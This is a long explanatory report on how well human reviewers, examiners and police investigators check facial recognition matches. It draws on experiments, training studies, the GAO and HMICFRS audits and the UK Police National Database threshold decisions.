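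Several of these studies emphasize that people with software did worse on average than the software alone. This may be the wrong comparison for judging oversight. A participant who copied every verdict in the experiment by Hua and colleagues would have scored 92.3%, well above the average, but would have caught none of the software's errors. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people with more trust in automation benefit more from its help, as one would expect when the software is usually right. The same experiments also found a fairly skilled subgroup who did better with the software than they or the software did alone. An agency that wants its reviewers to catch false matches should count how many they catch, and assess overall accuracy separately.

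### Scores, prompts and the order of events

In another experiment, with 75 people, Kokje and colleagues added a percentage similarity score to the software's verdict. Accuracy rose by about one point, and all of the gain came from pairs where the software was right. Where it was wrong, participants did slightly worse with the score, though the difference was too small to be reliable.

A score on a candidate list can change how similar a face looks to the person being sought. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, gave 149 people a picture of a robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent, with invented scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated similarity from 1 to 7, giving an average of 4.21 to whichever face had the 98 and 3.20 to the face with the 84. The face with the top score also came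 first, so position may explain some of this difference. The scores did not affect which candidate participants picked, but a criminal record did in a second task, where 51% of those who picked someone chose the man with convictions for similar crimes and 23% chose the man who had served in the military.

The frequency with which people picked anyone at all is more troubling than either bias. The culprit was never on the list, yet 74% chose a candidate in the task with scores and 57% in the task with biographies. The participants were online volunteers, most of whom failed an attention check, so professionals may well be more careful. But hiding the scores would not have let the volunteers know that "none of them" was the right answer.

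Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested several ways of letting people decide before seeing a verdict that might sway them. The software was right 92.5% of the time. In one test, 80 participants saw the verdict only if they asked for it, which they did for about a quarter of the pairs. Their overall accuracy was no better than when the verdict was always visible, because they asked when they were unsure and then tended to follow the advice, right or wrong. Offering a similarity score on request didn't help either.

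In the most interesting version, 86 participants answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. They then answered again. Accuracy reached 93.2%, just above the software's own. But this design did worse on the software's errors:

| When the verdict appeared | Software errors that participants ended up sharing |
|---|---|
| At once, with the faces | about 28% |
| Only after a disagreement | about 38% |

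In about 26% of the cases where the software was wrong, participants had made the same mistake on their own, so no warning appeared. In another 12%, they answered correctly, learned that the software disagreed, and changed to the wrong answer. These percentages are calculated from the published counts and are based on nine pairs of faces.

A prompt that asks reviewers to reconsider when they disagree with the software would be especially risky in a police search. When the system shows only possible matches, reviewers can disagree with it only by rejecting a candidate, so the prompt would appear after every rejection and never after an acceptance. It would be safer to keep the reviewer's first answer and send the disputed case to a second reviewer who knows neither opinion.

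Stewart and Kukucka recommend that face search systems hide the scores, shuffle the candidates and leave out biographical details. If reviewers need the scores, they should see them only after recording a decision, and the system should log any later change to that decision. A supervisor or defence lawyer could then see whether the reviewer had recognised the face before or after seeing the score, though the log would not prevent bias. Recording the reviewer's judgement first also lets the agency combine it with the score using a formula. In some tests the combination has been more accurate than either people or software alone, though Barragan and colleagues suspect that most of the gain came from people correcting the software's misses. Combining them would do less to catch false matches, which have high scores by definition.

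The drawback of hiding the verdict is that when the software is right far more often than the reviewer, as it usually is with good photographs, seeing its answer would improve most of hers. Showing the verdict may therefore suit a busy passport desk, where the main aim is to get each traveller's identity right in a few seconds and someone can question the traveller. In a police search, the reviewer is there to give a second opinion before anyone has met the suspect, so there is little point in having her repeat the software's answer.

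A developer can't completely hide the verdict either, because a reviewer knows that the software chose every face on the list, even if the order is random and the scores are missing. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest mixing in faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as look-alikes who died before it happened. The reviewer could then no longer assume that the software had a reason to suspect every candidate, and if she picked one of the added faces, the agency would learn of the mistake before anyone was arrested.

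## Passport officers, face examiners and the effect of training

Years of practice made no measurable difference to passport officers' accuracy in comparing faces, and short courses did not improve anyone's accuracy, but a small group of specialists did much better than the rest. Daily practice or a short course is therefore not a good reason for an agency to assume that its reviewers would do better than the untrained volunteers in these experiments.

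### Experience with candidate lists

When someone applies for an Australian passport, software searches existing passport photographs for the applicant's face, because a match under another name suggests fraud. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), the psychologist David White and three colleagues tested how accurately people review the results of such searches. Participants saw an applicant's photograph above eight candidates that the software had picked from more than a million. They had 18 seconds to choose the candidate who was the same person or answer that none was. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, which for adults had been taken almost ten years earlier on average.

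| Group | People | Training | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | None | 47.6% |
| Passport officers | 24 | Limited | 48.1% |
| Specialist examiners | 7 | Extensive | 69.1% |

The passport officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work. They had between two months and 26 years of service. Those who had served longer were no more accurate, but individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

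The officers' score of 48% is well above chance, since random guessing among the nine possible answers would be right 11% of the time. But someone who always answered "not there" would score 50% without catching any fraud, so the kind of error matters more than the total. When the applicant was missing from the list, the examiners wrongly chose a face about 25 percentage points less often than the students. When he was present, they picked the wrong person about 20 points less often, but overlooked him as often as everyone else.

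The examiners were therefore better at rejecting look-alikes, which is the skill that protects innocent people in a police search. But the study tested only seven examiners, so the true average for such specialists could plausibly be anywhere from the low 50s to the mid-80s. The study also doesn't show whether training made them better, because people who were good at the work may have chosen to stay in it, even though the passport office did not formally select its examiners for ability.

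*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier test in which officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They were no better than students at comparing one photograph with another, and again neither experience nor training explained why some did well.

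A likely reason is that officers rarely learn when they are wrong. White's team cites an estimate that one in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day would meet a fraudulent applicant about once every seven working days, and would probably never hear about the ones he missed. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) reports that security professionals also miss fake identity documents when these are rare, and recommends practice with feedback on both false documents and false identities.

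The software in the 2015 study put the right person among the first eight candidates about 90% of the time in a test with 1.6 million mugshots. The leading algorithms now do much better in far larger galleries, so a modern reviewer is less likely to receive a list that omits someone who is in the database. But better software does not make the other faces on the list easier to reject. Participants made many errors even when the applicant was not on the list, and ageing cannot explain those errors, because the list had no old photograph of him to recognise. White's team attributed them to the software's ability to find close look-alikes in a huge database.

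### Reviewers and examiners

The study took its names for the two kinds of passport staff from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which writes guidelines for people who compare faces. Its members include the FBI, the Australian Passport Office and London's Metropolitan Police. OSAC's *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2022), a draft, sets out three roles:

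- A facial assessor makes a quick check in the field or at a border, with the least rigour.
- A facial reviewer usually works through a candidate list and produces a lead or intelligence.
- A facial examiner makes a rigorous comparison of individual features. Courts may hear an examiner's conclusions as expert evidence.

This definition of "reviewer" is narrower than the usual one, which covers anyone who checks the software's output. It also depends on the task rather than the job title. Jennifer Coulson, who picked out Robert Williams, was an examiner for the Michigan State Police, but by this definition she was doing a facial reviewer's work.

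The division makes sense if police treat a match only as a lead, because a slower and better-trained examiner can correct the reviewer's mistake before trial. But Williams was jailed long before that could happen. In a police search, the facial reviewer decides whether an innocent person enters the investigation, and may have less training than the person who checks the match for court.

### Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms

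An eighteen-second limit is harsh for examiners, who may spend days on one comparison. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave professionals three months to compare 20 pairs of photographs using their usual tools. The researchers chose difficult pairs, twelve showing the same person and eight showing different people. They also tested super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces.

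Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair received a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

| Group | People | Median accuracy | Algorithm at a similar level |
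|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 2017, newer version (0.96) |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 2017, older version (0.85) |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 2017, older version (0.85) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 2016 (0.76) |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 2015 (0.68) |

The students did the test in one sitting, while the face specialists had three months, so the difference in time may explain part of the gap between them. It does not explain all of it, because the fingerprint examiners also had three months and did worse than all three groups of face specialists. Time and tools may also help explain why these facial reviewers clearly beat the students while the Australian passport officers did not.

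A person's job title was a poor guide to their accuracy. Each specialist group included someone who scored below the typical student, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors. The differences between examiners, facial reviewers and super-recognisers were too small to be statistically reliable. However, examiners rarely made the most dangerous mistake, which was to give the strongest "same person" rating to a pair showing different people. They did this in about four of their 456 judgements of such pairs (0.9%).

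### Combining independent judgements

Phillips and colleagues then averaged the ratings of people who had worked separately. Two facial reviewers matched one examiner, at 0.93. Three super-recognisers or four examiners reached a median of 1.0. Ten students reached only 0.88, below a single examiner. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores also gave 1.0, which was better than averaging the ratings of two examiners.

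Averaging ratings works because people make different mistakes. Suppose three examiners look at photographs of two different people and rate them +1, −2 and −2. The average is −1, so the two who noticed the difference outweigh the one who did not. If the same resemblance fools all three and they answer +1, +1 and +2, the average is also wrong.

The second check lacked this independence in both the Brandon Mayfield and Robert Williams cases, because the second examiner knew the first one's answer. An agency that already pays for two reviewers could have each of them rate the whole list alone, and compare the answers only afterwards, though this would take some extra time.

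A median of 1.0 means that the combined ratings put all 12 same-person pairs above the eight different-person pairs. Eight pairs are far too few to show that a team of examiners would hardly ever accept a stranger, and the test included no candidate lists or poor security footage.

The algorithms' scores are now mainly of historical interest. According to Edakoth and colleagues, government users typically require a miss rate below 5% with no more than one false match in a thousand comparisons, and modern software does far better on good photographs. With such photographs, an examiner might no longer improve on the software by averaging.

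Newer research on people supports the main finding. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) tested seven super-recognisers on the candidate lists from the Australian study. They answered 76% correctly, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students, although the gap between the two skilled groups could be due to chance. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale and agreed with one another more, while super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident ends. Two reviewers may therefore be equally accurate, but one who rates nearly everything +3 gives an investigator less help in deciding which leads need the most checking.

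### What professional courses change

Agencies often treat attendance at a course as proof of competence. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the materials of 11 courses, nine from government agencies in four countries and two from a private company. Most lasted one day. All taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature, and most explained how cameras and lighting change a person's appearance. Fewer than half mentioned that comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult, and only two gave error rates.

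The researchers then tested four of the courses. Trainees compared pairs of faces before and after the course, using two sets of equal difficulty. Control groups took unrelated or ineffective training.

| Course | Length | Trainees | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 hour, online | 60 students | None on any of three tests |
| C | Half a day, in person | 204 Australian government staff | None on any of three tests |
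| D | 3 days, in person | 32 UK police officers and staff | Small gains on two tests with good images, none on realistic casework |

A study can miss a real improvement because it is too small. Towler and colleagues therefore compared how likely their results would be if the training had no effect and if it worked. The results were more likely if the training had no effect, by a factor of 5 to 14 for the half-day course and 33 to 111 for the online courses.

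The three-day course introduced the detailed method that examiners use. Afterwards, trainees scored 93% on a standard test with studio photographs taken on the same day. On pairs like those in their daily work, such as a mugshot and a frame from a security camera, they scored 72%, and the control group of students scored 71%. Poor images may not contain the detail that the method relies on.

Before the second set of tests, the researchers asked participants whether they had improved. Of the staff on the half-day course, 93% believed they had, compared with 31% of the control group, who had taken a course in conflict resolution. Trainees' satisfaction therefore doesn't show whether this kind of course works. It may also be a warning sign, because a reviewer who wrongly thinks she has got better at spotting differences has less reason to ask for a second opinion. The study did not test whether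 the courses made staff less likely to ask for one.

It also did not test everything a course might teach. Someone could finish the half-day course no better at matching faces but better at recognising when a photograph is too blurred to search with, or more aware that a match does not justify an arrest. FISWG's training guidelines cover image quality and legal issues as well as comparison, and a fair test of that material would have trainees decide whether an image is usable and what action a match justifies.

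### Features, feedback and mentoring

Some kinds of instruction do help. Towler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which untrained people became more accurate when they compared faces feature by feature. In one version, participants rate the similarity of 11 features, such as the ears, eyes and nose, on a five-point scale before deciding whether the photographs show the same person. Edakoth and colleagues also cite evidence that directing beginners to particular features can improve their accuracy. An agency could build such ratings into the form reviewers fill in, so that they use the method on every case without having to remember it from a course.

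Telling people the right answer can also help, as can pairing them with someone better at the task. Towler and colleagues describe an experiment by Dowsett and Burton in which weaker performers who had worked with stronger ones did better on later tests. This kind of help may be part of how examiners develop, since they receive long mentoring on the job, while facial reviewers mostly depend on short courses.

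Official guidance has begun to reflect this. A draft OSAC guide (2024) would have competent mentors take trainees through mock cases and then supervised real ones, and record the feedback. NIST lists further OSAC guides in development, covering awareness training for assessors and training "to competency" for reviewers and examiners. But OSAC's *Evaluation into the validity of facial comparison training methods* (2023) treats the effectiveness of these methods as a question that still needs research.

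Mock cases have an important advantage over real ones, because their author knows the answer. In a real case, a mentor can usually offer only her own opinion, and if the same look-alike has fooled her, she will teach the trainee to trust the resemblance.

### Selecting people for ability

Training has so far produced smaller gains than selecting people who are already good at recognising faces. White, Towler and colleagues made this argument to the UK Parliament in 2021 in *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*. They described the ability to recognise faces as a stable trait, largely genetic and unrelated to general intelligence. Most people are poor judges of their own ability, so an agency has to test candidates instead of just asking for volunteers who think they are good with faces.

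Police in New South Wales have done this with help from White's university. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) describes tests that resemble the work, with photographs taken years apart and look-alikes chosen by face recognition software. According to UNSW (2023), even the people who qualified were wrong 20% of the time on average when they compared a selfie with a passport photograph, and the best of them was wrong 8% of the time. They were also no better than students at remembering where they had first seen a face, so an officer who excels at comparing photographs should not be treated as an unusually reliable witness to where he has seen someone before.

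The label "super-recogniser" needs some caution because, as *When two fields collide* (Bate, Portch and Mestry, 2021) points out, researchers do not define or identify super-recognisers consistently. People can also do very well on a short test by luck. A person who is right 80% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 pairs right. If an agency tested 1,000 people of exactly that ability, about 70 would score that high, and most of them would do worse on a second test.

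Selection can also find a gifted reviewer who notices that two men have different ears, but that reviewer may still need training to learn about candidate lists and the rules on arrest.

### The audit of federal training

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked how many staff had taken any course. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) covers seven law enforcement agencies that used commercial or non-profit search services between October 2019 and March 2022. All seven began using these services without requiring training in face recognition. The six with usable records ran about 63,000 searches, about 60,000 of them before they required training.

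Of the 196 FBI staff who had used Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, only ten had completed the Bureau's 24-hour course. The FBI recommended the course to one unit but did not require it. Even so, officials told the Bureau's AI Ethics Council that the unit's staff had to take it, and the council approved the unit's use of Clearview AI partly for that reason.

Requiring training did not guarantee attendance either. Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the immigration agency ICE, had required training since March 2021. Over the following year, 15 of its 106 Clearview users ran searches before completing it. They averaged 38 searches each, compared with 23 for trained users. The Marshals Service solved the problem more simply by cutting its active accounts from 103 to three, training all three users, and having them search for everyone else. The smaller group is also much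 easier to test and mentor.

The GAO made ten recommendations and has since closed seven, including all five that dealt with training:

- The FBI adopted a policy in December 2023 that requires training for staff who use face recognition services.
- Homeland Security Investigations introduced a process in June 2024 to give accounts only to trained staff, with a yearly check.
- Customs and Border Protection stopped using its two services and created an online course for staff who plan to use any others.

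All three open recommendations concern privacy. Two are for the Department of Justice, which as of January 2026 had given no expected completion date, and one is for the Department of Homeland Security.

The audit compared training records with lists of users, which is a reasonable way to check whether an agency follows its own rules. It does not show that the 186 untrained FBI staff compared faces worse than the ten who had taken the course. That course is about as long as the three-day one that Towler and colleagues tested and, like it, teaches feature analysis, so it might have done little to improve accuracy on poor images. It also teaches staff how to interpret search results, which may have been more useful. The FBI's new policy requires training to follow FISWG guidance, but the short courses that failed to improve accuracy also complied with FISWG's guidelines.

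### What a certificate can show

An agency that wants reviewers who can reject close look-alikes should select them with a test, because neither experience nor a short course has reliably produced that ability. It can teach them to compare features methodically, but should expect only modest gains, mostly on good images. Caution may be easier to teach. In the study by Phillips and colleagues, forensic professionals used the strongest ratings less often than students and super-recognisers did. The professionals included fingerprint examiners, who had no special training in faces, so people may learn this caution without first becoming experts in faces.

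Knowledge of the rules should be the easiest to teach, although none of these studies measured it. A few hours may be enough to explain when a search is lawful and what an investigator must do with the result. But attendance records would not show a misunderstanding like that of Donald Bussa, the Detroit detective who thought a line-up could confirm a match.

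## What users of the UK Police National Database understand

Donald Bussa's misunderstanding became public only because Robert Williams sued. In Britain, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, surveyed 779 users of the Police National Database (PND), which holds the custody photographs used in national face searches. It released the results in November 2026. A face match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

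### The operator and the investigating officer

Trained and licensed officers have been able to search the PND by face since 2013. An investigator with a picture of an unknown suspect sends it to one of these officers, called the operator here, who runs the search. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, the operator then compares the results with the picture by eye. If she confirms a match, she passes it to the investigator, who reviews it for accuracy and considers the rest of the evidence.

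The government treats these two checks as protection against a known fault in the software, which makes more false matches for some groups than for others. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* says police are confident that "established training, processes and operational practices protect the public from the identified bias".

Unlike many American searches, a PND search can return no possible matches. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports the police inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. In the other 26%, the operator could not choose a wrong face because the search returned none.

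About 216,000 searches a year gave an operator at least one face to accept or reject. If operators wrongly accepted a stranger in one in every 500 of these searches (an invented rate), about 430 innocent people a year would come to an investigator's attention.

The second check is weaker than it sounds if the officer only looks at the faces again. Suppose an operator accepts 20% of close look-alikes and an officer working alone would do the same. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 4%. But the officer sees only the faces that have already convinced the operator, and knows that they did, so the true figure would be between 4% and 20%. The officer adds much more by finding out where the suspect was at the time of the crime, or whether anything else connects the suspect to it. To do that, the officer has to know that the match is intelligence, the British term for information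 that guides an investigation but does not prove anything in court.

### What the survey measured

The 779 respondents were 13% of eligible users, which implies about 6,000 eligible users. About 260 respondents, or one third, were wrong or unsure. If the Home Office had drawn a random sample and everyone in it had replied, that result would be accurate to within about three percentage points. The greater risk is that the users who answered differ from the 87% who did not. The true share who were wrong or unsure could be anywhere from 4%, if every missing user knew the answer, to 91%, if none did.

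Neither extreme is likely. Users interested in face recognition were probably more willing to answer a survey about it and probably know more, so the real share may well be higher than a third. But officers who felt badly trained also had a reason to reply.

Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. Suppose, for example, that half of the third who were wrong or unsure gave a wrong answer, and that all of those who did were guessing between yes and no. About as many other respondents would have guessed right, so only half of all respondents would have known the answer.

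The question is also easier than the decisions officers have to make. Bussa could have answered it correctly and still made his mistake about the line-up. An officer may know that a match cannot be used to identify someone in court and still believe that he can arrest someone on the basis of a match and look for evidence afterwards.

Nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Some may have been trained earlier, and others may have forgotten a course, though they probably learned little from one they forgot within a year. This figure also does not show whether training would have corrected the wrong answers. The Home Office could get some idea of this by comparing the answers of respondents who remembered training with those of the rest.

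Finally, the survey covered people who use the database, so it may have missed investigators who only receive matches from an operator. The inspectorate's more serious concerns were about investigators.

### What inspectors found among investigators

The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned an inspection in November 2025 from His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS). In March and April 2026 the inspectors visited seven police forces and the National Crime Agency, as LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports. They found that experienced investigators generally understood the limits of a match. Less experienced ones often did not, and some "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". (RFR is retrospective facial recognition.)

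Less experienced investigators were also more likely to ask for a search, according to Biometric Update. A misunderstanding held by a minority of investigators may therefore affect a larger share of the matches that operators send out.

Experience seems to help here, although it did not improve passport officers' ability to compare faces. Feedback is a likely reason for the difference. Passport officers rarely learn that they have accepted the wrong face, but when an investigator submits a case based on a match alone, a supervisor or prosecutor may send it back and explain why. If feedback is the reason, new investigators could learn the rule from a few worked cases instead of years of corrections.

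The inspectors also found that some investigators had not corroborated matches well enough before acting on them. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. We cannot calculate an error rate from that number, because the inspectors saw only some forces and some cases. The number may also be too low. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says the inspectorate found that forces do not record how they use the technology, and inspectors cannot tell that an arrest began with a search if the file does not mention it.

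HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* partly blames training, which investigators did not always receive. Existing guidance is mostly for the operators who run the searches. Investigators, who decide whether to arrest, therefore get less instruction than operators, but they should get more if their check is supposed to correct the operators'.

Operators also had gaps in their understanding. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that auditors found users who had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. If the software searches for a bystander's face, an accurate match will identify the wrong person, and comparing the two faces will not reveal the mistake. The investigator therefore has to tell the operator which person to search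 for, and the operator has to crop the picture before searching.

In the searches, the inspectors found some custody photographs that police should have deleted. This is a privacy problem, but it can also mislead investigators. Police take these photographs on arrest, so the gallery includes people without convictions. An investigator who assumes that everyone in the PND is a criminal may find a match more convincing than it is, as volunteers did when Stewart and Kukucka assigned a criminal record to one of the candidates.

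In Big Brother Watch's response, its legal officer, Jasleen Chaggar, complained that officers were treating a match as evidence "rather than a probability score". Officers do need to stop treating a match as evidence, but the score is not a probability.

### Audits of one search in a hundred

Forces in England and Wales must audit 1% of their face searches. LBC gives the National Police Chiefs' Council's figures on how many did:

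| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the PND | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The categories add up to 43, the number of police forces in England and Wales, so only 12 forces can be said to have met the requirement. Some of the 22 may have done the audits but not reported them.

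Even if every force audited one per cent of its searches, some would learn little. Biometric Update reports that two forces made more than 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than a thousand. One per cent of 25,000 is 250 searches, enough to reveal most common faults, but one per cent of 1,000 is only ten. If one search in twenty used an unsuitable picture, an audit of ten would miss the problem about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A fixed minimum, say 100 searches or every search if a force made fewer, would suit small forces better than a percentage.

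An auditor can see that a picture was blurred or that an officer gave no reason for the search, but can't reliably tell when the operator accepted the wrong person as a match, because the auditor doesn't know who is in the picture either.

### The tests of the database's software

The PND's current face search software comes from Cognitec. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found that, at the threshold police were then using, the software returned more false matches for some groups than for others. Ethnic minorities were more likely than white people to appear in search results, women more likely than men, and people in their twenties more likely than people of other ages, according to LBC.

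One threshold can affect groups so differently because a face recognition algorithm may be worse at distinguishing people in some groups than in others. Pairs of photographs showing two strangers from a group it distinguishes poorly get higher similarity scores on average, so more of those pairs score above the threshold.

The difference depends on where the threshold is. Here is an invented example, with the number of searches in every 10,000 that return at least one innocent person:

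| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 500 | 450 | 10 to 1 |
| High | 1 | 20 | 19 | 20 to 1 |

The higher threshold nearly removes the difference between the groups in the number of people affected, but it doubles the ratio between them. People could therefore truthfully call the higher setting much fairer or less equal, depending on which measure they use. The number of false matches matters more to someone who might be arrested by mistake, and the higher threshold lowers it for both groups. Anyone who reports only the ratio leaves out whether the errors are common or very rare.

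Human review would reduce the number of false matches but not necessarily the disparity. Suppose operators reject 90% of the innocent people in both groups. At the low threshold, the 50 and 500 false matches become 5 and 50, and people in group B are still ten times as likely to be wrongly named. To remove the disparity, operators would have to accept look-alikes from group B only a tenth as often as those from group A. The Home Office could have tested whether they do, but its statement of confidence includes no such measurement.

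Biometric Update reports that HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The audits suggest that records are poor, so the lack of a firm finding is little evidence for or against such arrests.

### November 2024

After the laboratory's tests, police raised the PND's threshold. False and successful matches both fell. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold again later that month after what Biometric Update calls operational feedback. This feedback was the lobbying that Wilding and Boffey reported, by forces that wanted more potential suspects.

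The forces had a legitimate point. If the software no longer reports a successful match, a rapist or burglar may stay free, and police would never know they had missed him. Reviewers can't correct this error as they can a false match, because the culprit never appears in the results.

But a fall in the number of potential suspects is a poor measure of the harm, because a better threshold is supposed to remove potential suspects who are innocent. The chiefs needed to know how many true and false matches the lower setting would add, and how many of each their operators would accept. Suppose that the lower threshold adds 50 true matches and 1,000 look-alikes, and that operators accept 70% of the true matches:

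| Share of look-alikes that operators accept | Extra correct leads | Extra wrong leads | Share of extra leads that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35 | 10 | 78% |
| 5% | 35 | 50 | 41% |
| 20% | 35 | 200 | 15% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why managers could not make this decision well by looking only at the software. The lower threshold looks attractive if operators are very good, but if they are like the untrained volunteers in the experiments, who accepted 21% of the closest look-alikes, most of the extra leads would point to innocent people.

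The harm from a wrong lead also depends on what the investigator does with it. Many innocent suspects will never hear about a match if the investigator always corroborates it before acting, but they may be held overnight if the investigator arrests them first. A lower threshold is therefore easier to justify where investigators understand the rule on corroboration, and in 2026 the inspectors found that some investigators did not understand it.

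The chiefs probably did not have the figures they needed. According to Biometric Update, HMICFRS found in 2026 that forces often lacked the management information to judge how effectively they used the searches, and "couldn’t clearly show performance improvements" from them. Forces that could not show in 2026 how much the searches helped probably did not know in 2024 how many of the suspects they had lost were culprits.

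The chiefs also had a third option. Operators could search at the strict threshold first, and repeat the search at the lower one only if the first search found nobody and the crime was serious enough. They would then tell the investigator in their report which setting had produced the match. This would take some extra time in serious cases, but it would keep many innocent people from becoming suspects in minor ones.

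Few people outside the police could question the decision, because they did not know about it. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said that her office had learned of the bias only the week before. That was about a year after the threshold changed twice, and five years after the Court of Appeal ruled, in the Bridges case on live facial recognition, that a force had not done enough to check its software for bias. A defence lawyer in 2025 who wanted to know how far to trust a PND match would have lacked the same information.

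### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

Big Brother Watch cites Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, as an example of someone wrongfully arrested. It also mentions a roofer from Harlesden, in London, who had to go to court. Chaggar says officers have come to the homes of innocent people over crimes in towns they had never visited.

The Home Office describes a process in which a face match can lead to an arrest only after an operator has confirmed it and an investigating officer has reviewed it. If police arrest the wrong person after such a match, either both checks failed or someone skipped one. It is harder to tell why from the arrest alone, and the remedy depends on the reason. The operator may have seen a look-alike whom no reviewer could have ruled out, or she may have accepted a picture that was too poor to use. The officer may have compared the two faces, agreed with the operator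 and thought this corroborated the match. Or he may have known that he needed other evidence and decided to look for it after the arrest.

Better operators would help with a poor picture but not with a very close look-alike. If the officer treated his own impression of the faces as corroboration, he mistakenly counted one resemblance twice, much as Bussa did with the line-up. A rule like Detroit's, which requires independent evidence before an arrest, would have covered all of these possibilities. Asking the suspect where he was that day, before detaining him, might also have been enough.

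A few known cases can't show how often this happens in Britain, any more than the ACLU's list can for the United States.

### The data protection regulator's audits

The ICO separately audited police use of face recognition, and its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports on two forces. At Leicestershire Police, the auditors examined retrospective searches because the force was not using live recognition at the time. Essex Police had identified possible problems with accuracy and bias in its live recognition and paused it before the audit. The ICO found good practice and areas for improvement.

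Essex paused live recognition while it looked into a possible bias, unlike the police chiefs in 2024, who went back to a lower threshold after tests had found one. Pausing live recognition in one county is also far less disruptive than limiting a search that every force in England and Wales uses.

The regulator and the inspectorate reached similar conclusions about oversight. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* says the ICO wants forces to check their software for accuracy and bias, and to make sure they are allowed to use the images in their databases. A force could fulfil both of these organisational duties and still have investigators who think a match is evidence. The inspectors came closer to measuring individual knowledge, and the Home Office survey came closest because it included at least one question with a right answer.

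### The new software and the proposed law

The Home Office plans to replace the current software with an algorithm from Idemia. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026) describes the algorithm as highly accurate and "without bias". Police forces will be able to introduce it from 2027, and HMICFRS wants a new national search system in place by December of that year.

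A more accurate algorithm should produce fewer false matches, and if the Home Office is right about bias, those that remain should fall more evenly across groups. That would prevent some wrongful arrests even if users learned nothing new. But a test can't show that an algorithm is "without bias", only that differences between groups were small for the photographs and thresholds it covered. Police will also search with blurred frames from shop cameras, and a manager can quickly change the threshold, as the chiefs did in 2024.

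Operators will also have to relearn some things when the software changes. Their sense of what counts as a high score may be wrong at first, and the remaining false matches will probably be closer look-alikes. After months in which nearly every match proves correct, operators and investigators will also have less reason to expect a mistake. Forces should therefore test their operators again after the change.

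The legislation, which the government intends to include in its Police Reform Bill, focuses on police forces and their tools. It would create an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force using a technology, and would require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. Police would have to follow a new statutory code of practice. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over the work of several existing bodies.

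One proposed rule would allow police to use face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. This makes sense for street cameras but gives no guidance to an investigator who has a picture of an unknown burglar and a name from the Police National Database.

The code of practice could fill that gap by barring arrests based on a match alone, defining what counts as independent evidence and requiring operators to pass a test. But William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, points out in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that the government has not yet said what will go into the code and what into the law. He also asks what "meaningful oversight" will mean in practice and whether the watchdog will have enough resources.

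HMICFRS's 16 recommendations deal more directly with what people know. Biometric Update reports that the inspectors want the College of Policing, which sets police training standards, to review the training of PND users and to put guidance on face searches into the national courses for investigators by June 2027. They also want mandatory training to accompany the new national system. Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the PND for the police chiefs, said work on training and oversight was already under way and investigators must make further checks before they act on a match.

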